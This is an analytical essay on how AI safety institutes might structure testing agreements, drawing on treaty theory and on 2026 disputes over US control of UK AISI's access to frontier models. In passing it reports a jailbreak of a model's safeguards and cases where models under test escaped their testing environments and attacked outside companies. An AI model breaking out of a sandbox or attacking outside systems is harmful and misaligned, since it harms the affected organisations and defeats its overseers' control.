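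Investment treaties are easy to conclude because nearly all share the same general structure, and easy to monitor because the affected company notices a violation at once. Human rights agreements are hard to monitor, but abuses inside one country usually do little material harm to others, so the founders were unwilling to concede much for wider membership. In climate negotiations, the European Union let Japan, Canada and Russia count extra forests and other carbon sinks towards their Kyoto Protocol targets, and all three ratified the protocol.

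These cases make the model plausible but hardly test it. Thompson and Verdier acknowledge that transaction costs are notoriously difficult to measure, and they assigned the ratings themselves, already knowing what form each regime had taken. Their prediction that the trade regime would exclude many states is only partly right, since more than three-quarters of all states had joined by the end of the 1986–1994 trade talks.

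They also consider the explanation Cha favours for East Asia, that powerful states choose whatever gives them the most leverage. They reply that if leverage alone explained the choice, powerful states would always deal with weaker ones separately, which they do not. This is a fair point about regimes in general, though it leaves open what American leaders wanted in the 1950s. A multilateral treaty is also not a more advanced stage that bilateral arrangements eventually reach. Thompson and Verdier (2010) observe in *Multi-Lateralisms*, an earlier version of the argument, that the investment regime seems no weaker than the trade regime.

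### Cheaper each, dearer in total

The claim that bilateral agreements take less effort to negotiate is ambiguous, because it could be about one agreement or several. Two governments can usually agree with less effort than ten, but nine bilateral negotiations may still take more effort than a single multilateral one.

Thompson and Verdier argue that the cost of a negotiation rises with the number of countries, but more slowly than the number of pairs. They compare one negotiation among 100 countries with the 4,950 that would take place if every pair negotiated separately. This comparison counts against a system in which every pair of countries has its own agreement. It counts far less against a hub-and-spoke system, which needs only 99 agreements because one country signs with each of the others.

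Defenders of hub and spokes therefore need a claim about totals. Let *m* be the number of partners, *B* the cost of one bilateral agreement, *M* the cost of one multilateral agreement and *S* the member surplus. Separate agreements are cheaper for the hub if

*mB* − *M* < *S*.

The extra cost of making all the separate agreements has to be smaller than what the hub saves by tailoring them. Showing that *B* is smaller than *M* does not establish this.

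### An illustration with nine partners

This example uses invented numbers to show how the trade-off works. A hub wants nine foreign institutes to join a testing arrangement. Joining costs the first institute 1 unit, the second 2 units, and so on up to 9. The costs might come from building secure premises or giving up a preferred method, and the hub can offset them with money, computing power or early access to findings.

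Under a uniform agreement, the hub has to pay each of its nine partners 9 units, or 81 in all. Tailored payments total 45, which saves 36, but they require nine agreements instead of one. If every agreement costs the same, tailoring is worthwhile as long as the eight extra agreements cost less than 36 units, or 4.5 each.

Thompson and Verdier make the same simplifying assumption, that an agreement costs a fixed amount however many parties it has. In practice ten governments would probably need much longer than two. The threshold rises as the multilateral agreement becomes more expensive:

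| Cost of the multilateral agreement | Tailoring is worthwhile if a bilateral agreement costs |
|---|---|
| The same as one bilateral agreement | less than 4.5 units |
| As much as three | less than 6 |
| As much as five | less than 9 |
| As much as seven | less than 18 |
| As much as nine or more | any amount |

The hub can also combine the two approaches. Suppose again that every agreement costs the same, here 4.5 units. One uniform agreement would then cost the hub 85.5 units in total, as would nine tailored ones. But the hub could put the five cheapest partners into a common agreement at 5 units each and make separate agreements with the other four. It would pay 25 units to the first five, 30 to the rest and 22.5 for the five agreements, a total of 77.5. Moving a sixth partner into the common agreement would save the 4.5 units spent on a separate one, but it would add 5 units in payments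 because the first five would each receive one more unit. Combining the approaches saves the most when the uniform and tailored structures cost the same, as they do here.

If each partner's membership is worth 10 units to the hub, the hub will leave some partners out. A separate agreement with the sixth partner would cost it 10.5 units, 6 in payment and 4.5 to conclude the agreement, which is more than the hub would gain.

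The calculation so far takes the hub's point of view. The 36 units that a uniform agreement "wastes" go to the partners. The institute with the lowest cost gets 8 units more than it needed, so its government has good reason to prefer the uniform agreement. For the ten parties together, the payments cancel out and only the time and money spent on agreements are lost. By that measure, one multilateral agreement is better unless it costs more than nine bilateral ones.

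The size of the surplus also depends on what the hub gives its partners. Money given to one partner is no longer available for another, but a test report or free software such as Inspect can go to a tenth institute at almost no extra cost. Access to an unreleased model is more like money, because each additional tester raises the risk of a leak.

A single agreement can also set different terms for different members, as the Kyoto Protocol did with its emissions targets. The hub could list nine different payments in one text and pay 45 units while concluding only one agreement. But partners who see one another's terms may hold out for better ones. Thompson and Verdier point out that with separate deals, the founder doesn't have to justify each payment in front of the other partners.

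Tailoring also works only if the hub knows what joining costs each partner. If it relies on their word, every institute has a reason to claim a cost of 9. The hub would then pay 81 units anyway and still have nine agreements to conclude. Thompson and Verdier conclude that a founder in this position should make one uniform offer. A hub can find out roughly how many staff a foreign institute has, but it can less easily judge how much trouble the institute's government would face at home for relying on an American or British tester.

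### The cost of reconciling results

In the model, a founder's problem is solved once members have signed and complied. Institutes that test AI models also face a reconciliation cost. If they use different methods, someone has to work out why their scores differ before one institute can rely on another's result.

A trial by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) illustrates the work involved in reconciling separate tests of one model. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone could download. Their specialists met every week, used two software platforms and recorded their settings. When their scores on a set of school mathematics problems still differed by more than five percentage points, they exchanged code and output logs, read through the transcripts together and corrected the code.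 The scores had differed because the programs extracted answers from the model's output in different ways and allowed it different lengths of reasoning. Reconciling secret tests of an unreleased model would probably take more effort, since the institutes could not exchange logs as freely.

Nine partners form 36 pairs. Suppose each partner keeps its own method under separate agreements, and every pair wants to compare results, which costs 0.25 units per pair. A common agreement gives everyone the same method and, for simplicity, removes this cost. The comparisons then use up 9 of the 36 units that the hub's tailoring saves. If the hub bears this cost, the threshold for an agreement falls from 4.5 units to about 3.4. At 1 unit per pair, the comparisons use up the whole saving, however little the agreements cost.

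The problem grows with membership. The next table adds partners in groups of nine, each with costs from 1 to 9 units, and returns to the assumption that all agreements cost the same.

| Partners | Saved by tailoring | Pairs of partners | Reconciliation cost | Tailoring is worthwhile if an agreement costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36 | 36 | 9 | less than 3.4 |
| 18 | 72 | 153 | 38.25 | less than 2.0 |
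| 27 | 108 | 351 | 87.75 | less than 0.8 |
| 36 | 144 | 630 | 157.5 | never |

Without reconciliation, the threshold would stay above 4 units throughout. When the number of partners doubles, the saving doubles and the number of pairs roughly quadruples. This result depends on the new partners resembling the old ones. If each newcomer were more expensive than the last, the surplus under a uniform agreement would also grow roughly with the square of the membership, and tailoring could keep its advantage.

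In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, the hub can tailor the payments and still put the same method into all nine agreements. Each partner then checks its results against the hub's, which takes nine comparisons instead of 36. But every partner's results then depend on the hub's method being sound, and the hub has to get nine partners to adopt each revision.

Governments can also negotiate in one format and sign in another. *The Political Economy of Bilateralism and Multilateralism* compares trade, which has a multilateral agreement, with taxation, where about 2,000 bilateral treaties keep people and companies from being taxed twice on the same income. The final agreements differ, but the bargaining is quite similar in the two fields. Institutes could likewise work out a method together and then put it into separate agreements.

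At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the institute network presented its first guidance on best practice, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. It covers the settings under which a model produces its answers, the criteria for scoring them, the logs that evaluators should keep and common ways of finding errors. If institutes follow it, they will have fewer differences to reconcile whichever structure their governments choose. But the guidance is voluntary, and institutes that share a method may still have to reconcile their results. In a 2024 trial, the American and Singaporean institutes gave the model the same worked examples and still obtained different scores at first.

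### Bilateral deals as part of the non-proliferation regime

In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier (2008) applies the same reasoning to the 1968 treaty in which most states gave up the right to build nuclear weapons. He argues that bilateral deals helped make this multilateral regime work.

In his account, states fell into three groups. Mexico, Peru and others with little interest in nuclear weapons joined on the treaty's own terms, which included access to civilian technology. A second group also needed protection or pressure from a superpower. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium for a bomb, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor and promised to keep its troops in the country, and South Korea gave up the purchase. No available offer was enough for a third group, and India,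 Pakistan and Israel never signed.

Verdier works out the price of a state's cooperation. Let *z* be the value that the state places on having the weapons because of a rivalry with a neighbour, *c* the cost of building them, and *d* the penalty for staying outside the treaty. The payment needed to bring it in is

*z* − *c* − *d*.

The more suppliers of nuclear technology can hurt a state that stays out, the less they need to offer it to join. They also have to deter members from cheating. If *q* is the chance that cheating goes undetected, the penalty for cheating has to be *d* + (*z* − *c*) × *q*/(1 − *q*). The fraction *q*/(1 − *q*) is 1 when inspectors catch half of all cheats and 9 when they catch one in ten.

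Verdier tested the argument by examining when about 150 countries ratified the treaty. At any given time, a country in a long-running rivalry was about 41 per cent less likely to ratify than a similar country without one. A superpower's promise of defence raised the rate of ratification by about 71 per cent. Latin American members of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty with the United States, were an exception he could not explain.

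He also found that countries ratified at about half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991, when the suppliers were divided. The United States, Canada and Australia controlled most of the uranium, but France, Germany and others were willing to sell the plants for processing it. Ratifications became more frequent again after the suppliers reunited.

The evidence supports a mixture of instruments more strongly than bilateral deals in particular. Verdier counts NATO's guarantees as bilateral because he considers only the United States indispensable to the alliance, but they came from a multilateral treaty. The suppliers also reunited just as the Cold War ended, so his figures cannot separate the effects of the two events.

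AI testing only partly meets the conditions of Verdier's model. The model treats the suppliers as a single player, but frontier developers are divided mainly between the United States and China. A government that rejects an American offer can also keep testing open-weight models, so the model's *d* is small and the hub has to offer more. The hub also has to offer something that belongs to private companies.

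A hub could punish outsiders by withholding its findings, but this threat is least credible when the findings are most important. If a model can break into widely used business software, leaving a foreign government uninformed may expose the hub's own companies to attacks through that government's networks. The nuclear suppliers had a comparable problem, since refusing to sell meant losing business, and their cooperation broke down for more than a decade.

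The model also assumes that the suppliers know each state's costs. The suppliers could at least observe a country's wars and wealth. Among institutes, the hub has less information about its partners' costs, and the partners have the same incentive to exaggerate as in the example of nine partners.

How hard it is to monitor partners depends on what they have promised. Other institutes can check whether a partner followed an agreed method by examining its logs or repeating the test. It is much harder to find out who leaked details of an unreleased model when the developer, the hub and several partners all had them. Because a leaker is unlikely to be caught, the hub would need very heavy penalties to deter leaks, and it may prefer to share the model with fewer partners.

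A more basic difference is that the bilateral deals in Verdier's case supported a treaty that set the same central obligation for every non-nuclear member. Institutes have a forum and voluntary guidance, but no such treaty. His argument therefore supports using bilateral deals to bring reluctant partners up to a common standard, but not as a substitute for one.

### What the price of an agreement leaves out

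Gabriella Blum, a law professor at Harvard, warns in *Bilateralism, Multilateralism, and the Architecture of International Law* (2008) against judging an agreement by how efficiently governments negotiated it. One large negotiation may take fewer resources than thousands of small ones and still produce a worse result. The text may be vague because it has to suit everyone. A state can also weaken a treaty during the talks and then decline to join, as the United States did with the International Criminal Court.

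States also often attach reservations when they ratify a multilateral treaty, and Blum says these reservations in effect turn the treaty into a series of bilateral ones. Thompson and Verdier's pure multilateral agreement, with identical terms for everyone, is therefore rarer in practice than in their model. In the example, institutes that signed a common text with reservations about method would still have to reconcile their results.

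Blum's most useful distinction is between coordination and cooperation. In a coordination problem, states mainly need to agree on the same rule, and once they have, none gains by departing from it. Her examples include radio frequencies and air traffic codes, and she thinks multilateral treaties usually suit such problems best. She also sees uniform measurements and standardised quality tests becoming the global norm. In a cooperation problem, each party is tempted to break its promise, and bilateral agreements are easier to monitor and enforce. She notes that governments share intelligence mostly through bilateral channels, which allow secrecy.

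AI testing involves both kinds of problem. Agreeing on how to score a test is largely a coordination problem, although an institute that has spent years on its own software will want the others to adopt it. Sharing an unreleased model is closer to sharing intelligence. A calculation that treats every agreement as equally difficult misses this difference. Blum adds that even coordination may not require a large conference, because a few powerful states can sometimes settle on a rule that the rest then have to follow.

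She also notes that agreements can be hard to change later. Amending a multilateral treaty for all its members normally requires each member's consent. Two governments can revise a bilateral agreement more easily, which matters when a test may become obsolete within months. But a strong party can use the same flexibility to force new terms on a weak one.

Blum's account also complicates Verdier's case for side deals. If reluctant states receive extra rewards, others may hold out for them too. She cites North Korea, which withdrew from the non-proliferation treaty and demanded American commitments as a condition for returning. In the example of nine partners, an institute that would have joined for 3 units may wait once it learns that another received 9.

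Early bilateral agreements can also make a later common agreement harder to reach. Egypt and Sudan divided the waters of the Nile between themselves in 1959 without the eight other countries on the river, and Blum finds that such earlier deals now hinder a wider accord. She also doubts that a multilateral investment treaty is still feasible when some 2,000 different bilateral ones already exist. But bilateral agreements let governments try out several arrangements before choosing one for general use. Much of the modern law of war, for example, developed from rules that warring parties had first agreed between themselves. This is an advantage for institutes whose methods are still changing, provided that their agreements let them replace those methods with a common standard later.

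## Who controls access to the models

The country at the center of a set of bilateral agreements can offer its partners only what it controls. Eisenhower could withhold aircraft from Chiang because the US government controlled their supply. The AI models that foreign institutes want to test belong to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies, so an institute needs the developer's consent. During 2026 foreign institutes also came to depend on the US government, which had begun by arranging its own voluntary tests and then started to influence who else could get access to a new model.

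### Agreements between institutes and developers

In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its agreements with developers cover testing before a model's release, assessment afterwards and other research, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities.

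CAISI renegotiated its older agreements at about the same time to align them with the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding. NIST's announcement does not mention foreign institutes.

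UK AISI also depends on voluntary cooperation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, and that giving it that power would require legislation. Developers do benefit from cooperating, since UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release.

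CAISI and UK AISI have similar formal positions, but American developers have more reason to give CAISI access because the US government can restrict their exports, while the UK government has no comparable power over them.

### How American control grew in 2026

Axios describes the May agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told several agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing models before release. A developer can ask the government whether its model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.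 The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but points to the arrangements it sets up, including a government-managed review period. Most of these arrangements are outside CAISI. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. The agencies that design the framework must consult the Department of Commerce, CAISI's parent, but need not let it lead. A foreign institute that works well with CAISI may therefore have little contact with the officials who run the review. It may also be told that a model has crossed the American threshold but not how the Americans measured it.

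The order does not mention foreign institutes either. If UK AISI counts as one of the "other trusted partners", a developer that follows the framework will give the institute a model up to 30 days after giving it to the US government.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration used export-control law to order Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch off both models for every customer to comply.

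In its letter, the government did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company objected that other public models could do the same without a jailbreak. It also said it supported letting the government block unsafe releases, as long as a law set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

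In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, the US government, UK AISI and others worked with Anthropic, together spending thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. None of them found a jailbreak that worked across a broad range of tasks. Despite this testing, the model became unavailable after officials heard of a narrower jailbreak.

Two weeks after the directive, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. The government then lifted the export controls, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5. But Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that the government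 still had no set process for approving frontier models.

Also in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. According to Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios's source said officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and denied that the administration was becoming stricter in general. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the company did not want the arrangement to be long-term.

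CNBC reported in July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government was now deciding which companies and other organisations got early access to the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen for themselves, through their Project Glasswing and Daybreak programmes. One of CNBC's sources expected the White House to approve partners through Gold Eagle, a new clearing house for software vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

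The report and the denial could both be accurate. The June order invites developers to choose early partners together with the government, so officials could have the final say over the list without formally approving a release. But a company that had seen Anthropic switch off two models in June had good reason to accept whatever officials suggested.

On 4 August administration officials met the leading companies to settle the review process. The review applies only to closed models, which their developers keep under tight control, according to *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP on TechCentral.ie. The exemption for open models is probably meant to help American companies compete with Chinese developers, who publish their models. The deadline in the June order had passed on 1 August without a public announcement, and it was unclear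 whether the White House would ever release the details. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, complained that the country still had no predictable statutory process.

Exempting open models does little for foreign institutes, because the review still covers the models that they can get only from the developer.

### The September request

Anthropic released a model without giving it to UK AISI before anyone had reported a request from the White House. It launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says that American testing organisations had received the model but UK AISI had not. The article relies on the *Financial Times* and describes fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1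 to UK AI Security Institute* (Business Matters, 2026) adds that Anthropic had never before bypassed UK AISI when releasing a model. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

By contrast, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release in early September, although OpenAI rated the model's cyber ability as "critical".

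On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices behind the request about GPT-5.6. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the day after Politico published it.

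The administration official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were safe before the companies shared them with partners. The second was that the developers were American companies and the White House had followed the same policy with each new frontier model. According to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), President Trump had also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

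Neither company publicly explained itself. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The White House did not respond to either outlet. Kommersant, citing Politico, reports that the companies did not object to the request.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision. According to its account, summarised in Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), UK AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, lobbied for it behind the scenes. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The evidence that access resumed is firmer for OpenAI,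 because UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report and the *Telegraph*'s. The restriction itself may have lasted longer, since nobody has published the dates when officials made and withdrew the request.

The missing date also makes it hard to explain Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1. Butcher and Kommersant both present that decision as a response to the request. But Anthropic launched the model 23 days before Politico's report, and Kommersant places the American decision in late September. Either officials made the request earlier, or Anthropic held the model back for another reason, such as the commitment on releases it gave Lutnick in June. The official's remark that the policy applied to each new frontier model supports an earlier request. OpenAI's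 cooperation over GPT-6 Astra doesn't rule out an earlier request, because the US government may already have finished with that model.

It is also unclear which models the September request affected. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links it to the three models launched on 22 September. Those models were already public when Politico's story appeared, so it was too late to test them before release. Neither government has announced the terms of the reversal. Developers may now share a model with UK AISI before its release, but the institute might still have to wait until American agencies have finished.

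### The security case for testing at home first

There are good reasons to limit who holds an unreleased model, especially one without its cyber safeguards. Anyone who stole the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that UK AISI tested in November could try to break into real companies' networks with it. If American agencies have the model first, they can use it to find and repair flaws in American systems before more people get access to it.

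Each additional testing site is also another place where a model under test could attack outside systems. On 21 July OpenAI confirmed that its software had escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI later identified three more companies that its models had targeted, and that Anthropic found three cases in which models under test had broken into other organisations' systems.

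These arguments support keeping the number of testers small and their premises secure, but they are weaker as a reason to exclude UK AISI in particular. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, told the *Guardian* that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, an attacker could steal a model directly from its developer, so withholding it from UK AISI removes only part of the risk. None of the reports on the September request described a leak from UK AISI.

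A short security review also does not easily explain the order in which organisations received Mythos 5.1. American organisations were using the model from the beginning of September, but the institute still did not have it when the *Financial Times* reported this about a week later. If the American review was only meant to come first, it should have been over by the launch. Officials may have wanted these American organisations to repair their systems before any foreigner had the model. That would fit the first reason the official gave Politico, but it is a longer head start than "until the US government has tested them" suggests.

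Britain has the same interest in repairing its systems early. Its banks and hospitals use much of the same software as American ones, and finance ministers and central bankers had already held crisis meetings about the first Claude Mythos. A delay that protects American networks leaves British ones exposed for longer if attackers get the model, or a rival with similar abilities, in the meantime.

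UK AISI could test a model while the American agencies are still testing it, which would avoid extra delay. If the American agencies used all of the 30 days in the June order and UK AISI then needed four, as it did in November, the developer would wait 34 days instead of 30. Companies that compete on release dates may refuse even that, in which case the institute would receive the model too late to influence the release. The testing of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that simultaneous testing is feasible, since UK AISI's four days with the model fell within the 18 days that SecureBio spent on it.

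### How far the United States resembles Cha's hub

In Cha's powerplay account, the United States kept separate ties with each of its Asian allies in order to control them. As in that account, partners in AI testing cannot get what they need elsewhere. Few companies outside the United States and China build frontier models. Open-weight models are the closest substitute, and they are improving. The Next Web reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 matched or exceeded Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, but CAISI and UK AISI found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability. Ties with other institutes do not replace access to those models either. Britain's renewed agreement with Canada, for example, could not have supplied a copy of Mythos 5.1.

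Britain depends on the United States more than the reverse. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe UK AISI's work as built around access to the most advanced models before release. The United States can test those models itself, although it also uses British work. American evaluators, for example, run tests with UK AISI's Inspect software, but Britain cannot easily use it as leverage because it is free.

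The US government controls the models through its jurisdiction over the companies that own them. In 2026 it did so by making agreements with developers, sending them requests and, in June, issuing an order. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the June order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. The order was the only one of these measures that a company could not lawfully refuse, although a request carries more weight when the government making it has recently issued such an order.

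Because the hub's partners get access to models through companies, American control has gaps that Eisenhower's did not. Companies may respond differently to Washington. Developers can give a model to UK AISI before anyone asks them not to, and they have their own reasons to want good testers. Google DeepMind, one of the three developers in the *Telegraph*'s account, is American-owned but based in London, so British law applies more directly to it than to OpenAI or Anthropic. The United States also has no control over Chinese developers, or over weights that someone has already downloaded.

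The motive for control is also different. Rhee and Chiang threatened to start wars that could have drawn in the United States, whereas the worst a foreign institute could plausibly do is leak a model or lose control of one during a test. The United States can prevent this by not sharing the model. American leaders in the 1950s drew close to risky allies because they thought they could not abandon them, but in September 2026 the White House could keep an ally at a distance with little immediate harm to itself.

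There is also no evidence that it used access as Eisenhower used the aircraft, which he released only after Chiang had accepted limits on attacks against mainland China. None of the reports on the September request mentions any promise Britain had to make. The two governments did disagree about policy. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had told the United Nations that he would use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue common international safety standards, while Trump wanted developers largely to police themselves. But if American officials had hoped to soften British policy, there was little sign that they had succeeded. When the *Telegraph* reported the reversal, Narayan was preparing to give a speech the next day arguing that AI companies could not regulate themselves and announcing stricter rules on reporting AI-related security breaches.

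The mandate of CAISI, the American testing centre, could lead it to offer model access to partners that adopt its standards. By November 2026 NIST had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. So far there is no public record that it has offered access on these terms.

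The United States is therefore a hub, but it lacks Cha's reason for keeping the partners separate. It can restrict access for one partner or all of them, but it has no evident need to stop them from meeting in a common forum. The remaining explanation is Izumikawa's, that the partners stay apart because each gets what it needs from the hub. The September episode is a reason to doubt that they can count on the hub to keep meeting those needs.

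### Whether a multilateral body would have escaped the request

In September, UK AISI lost access because of a foreign government's decision, which supporters of a single testing body might take as evidence for their side. A body set up by many states would be more independent of any one of them, but it could lose access in the same way. The White House sent its request to the developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic would be just as subject to American law if the tester were an international organisation in Geneva.

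Moving the body to Washington would not solve the problem. The June directive barred foreign nationals from accessing two models anywhere, including inside Anthropic's offices. An international body would employ many foreigners, and a similar order would stop them from working on the model even in the United States. Only its American staff could continue, which would undermine the purpose of having an international body.

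If the United States had joined an international body and promised access in a treaty, the September request would have broken a commitment to every other member. The request would have been politically riskier, and the other governments could have protested together. But American negotiators would probably insist on an exception for national security, as governments often do in trade agreements, and the official's first reason would easily fit it. If the United States stayed out, the body would have no more right of access to American models than UK AISI has now. Trump's remark about "globalist" organisations does not suggest that his administration would treat the body more generously than it treats Britain.

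A joint protest may also take longer. Narayan appears to have regained access within a few weeks by lobbying on behalf of one government with a long-standing relationship with Washington. Ten governments would first have to agree on what to ask for, and some might prefer not to quarrel with the United States.

A single body could also make an interruption more damaging. In September, the other institutes could still hope to learn from American results, and those with their own arrangements with developers kept them, as far as anyone has reported. If all countries relied on one tester, a single request to the developers would leave every country without independent results before release.

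This argument depends on where the developers are. If companies in several member states built frontier models, no single government could cut off the body's access to all of them, and a multilateral structure would protect its members better than it would today. A treaty could also give the body the legal power to compel access, but that power would bind American companies only if the United States wrote it into domestic law.

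In September, Britain lacked the protection of a US government promise about the order and timing of tests. A bilateral agreement could include one. For example, the two governments could agree that developers may give UK AISI a new model as soon as American agencies finish their review, if not earlier, and that any longer delay needs a written reason. A future administration could still break such a promise, as it could break a treaty, but British officials would at least know what they had lost and when. In September, they had to confirm this through the press.

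## Agreements between the institutes and the risk of conflict among them

In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold models from UK AISI. Britain and the United States had signed an agreement on AI testing more than two years earlier, which covered methods, staff and information, but not access to unreleased models. The other known agreements between institutes cover much the same things. They show how far America's partners have built ties with one another and whether those ties cause problems.

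### The American–British memorandum of 2024

On 1 April 2024 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding, a form that governments use to record intentions, usually without binding themselves in law. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two countries' institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and procedures. They also planned to carry out at least one joint testing exercise, do research together and explore staff exchanges. The partnership took effect immediately, according to the US Department of Commerce.

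The most specific of these promises was the joint test of a publicly accessible model, which the institutes could run without special access from a developer. They ran it that autumn with Singapore's institute, testing Llama 3.1 405B.

The promise to share information was broader, covering all the institutes' activities, but easier to avoid because sharing had to be "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". If a developer lent an institute a model under a contract with a confidentiality clause, the institute could keep its findings from the other institute without breaking the memorandum.

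The September request did not break the published terms, because they do not give either institute a right to test unreleased models or specify which country tests first.

From the start, the two governments also committed in writing to developing similar collaborations with other countries, building links among those countries and working on international testing standards. In Cha's account of East Asia, by contrast, the United States preferred to keep its allies apart.

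### The renewal between Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada announced a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024. They renewed it on 13 October 2026, while Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, was in London, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) gives the same terms, which cover three areas.

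The two countries will work on interoperable rules, similar enough for one country to recognise practices that follow the other's. They will also look for areas where a common international standard might be possible later. They will share more information about AI security, and sensitive reports may go through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. Their institutes will hold regular exchanges about what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them.

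Much of this is tentative. The governments will "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, a word Britain and the United States also used about staff in 2024. They announced no budget, no deadline and no first test. The agreement also doesn't give either institute access to any model.

### Which ties run through Washington

CSIS listed the bilateral partnerships that had formed or were forming by autumn 2024. Besides its memorandum with Britain, the United States had set up a dialogue with the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that represents the EU in the institute network. Britain had partnerships with Canada and France, and the EU and Japan had said their institutes would cooperate.

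Canada and Germany have since formed an alliance on AI, but it is not an agreement on testing. Hogg (2026), in *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*, reports that Solomon showcased the alliance at a conference in September 2026. His talks in Berlin that autumn focused on AI sovereignty, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026). The term usually means a country's ability to build and run AI without depending on foreign suppliers. The alliance may in time reduce both countries' dependence on American companies.

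| Partners | What they agreed | Is the United States a party? |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | Shared methods, one joint test, possible staff exchanges (2024) | Yes |
| United States and EU | Dialogue on developing evaluation tools together (2024) | Yes |
| Britain and Canada | Standards, information and technical exchanges (2024, renewed 2026) | No, but sensitive reports may use Five Eyes channels |
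| Britain and France | Partnership on AI safety (by 2024) | No |
| EU and Japan | Cooperation between their institutes in prospect (2024) | No |
| Canada and Germany | Alliance on AI, with a focus on sovereignty (by September 2026) | No |

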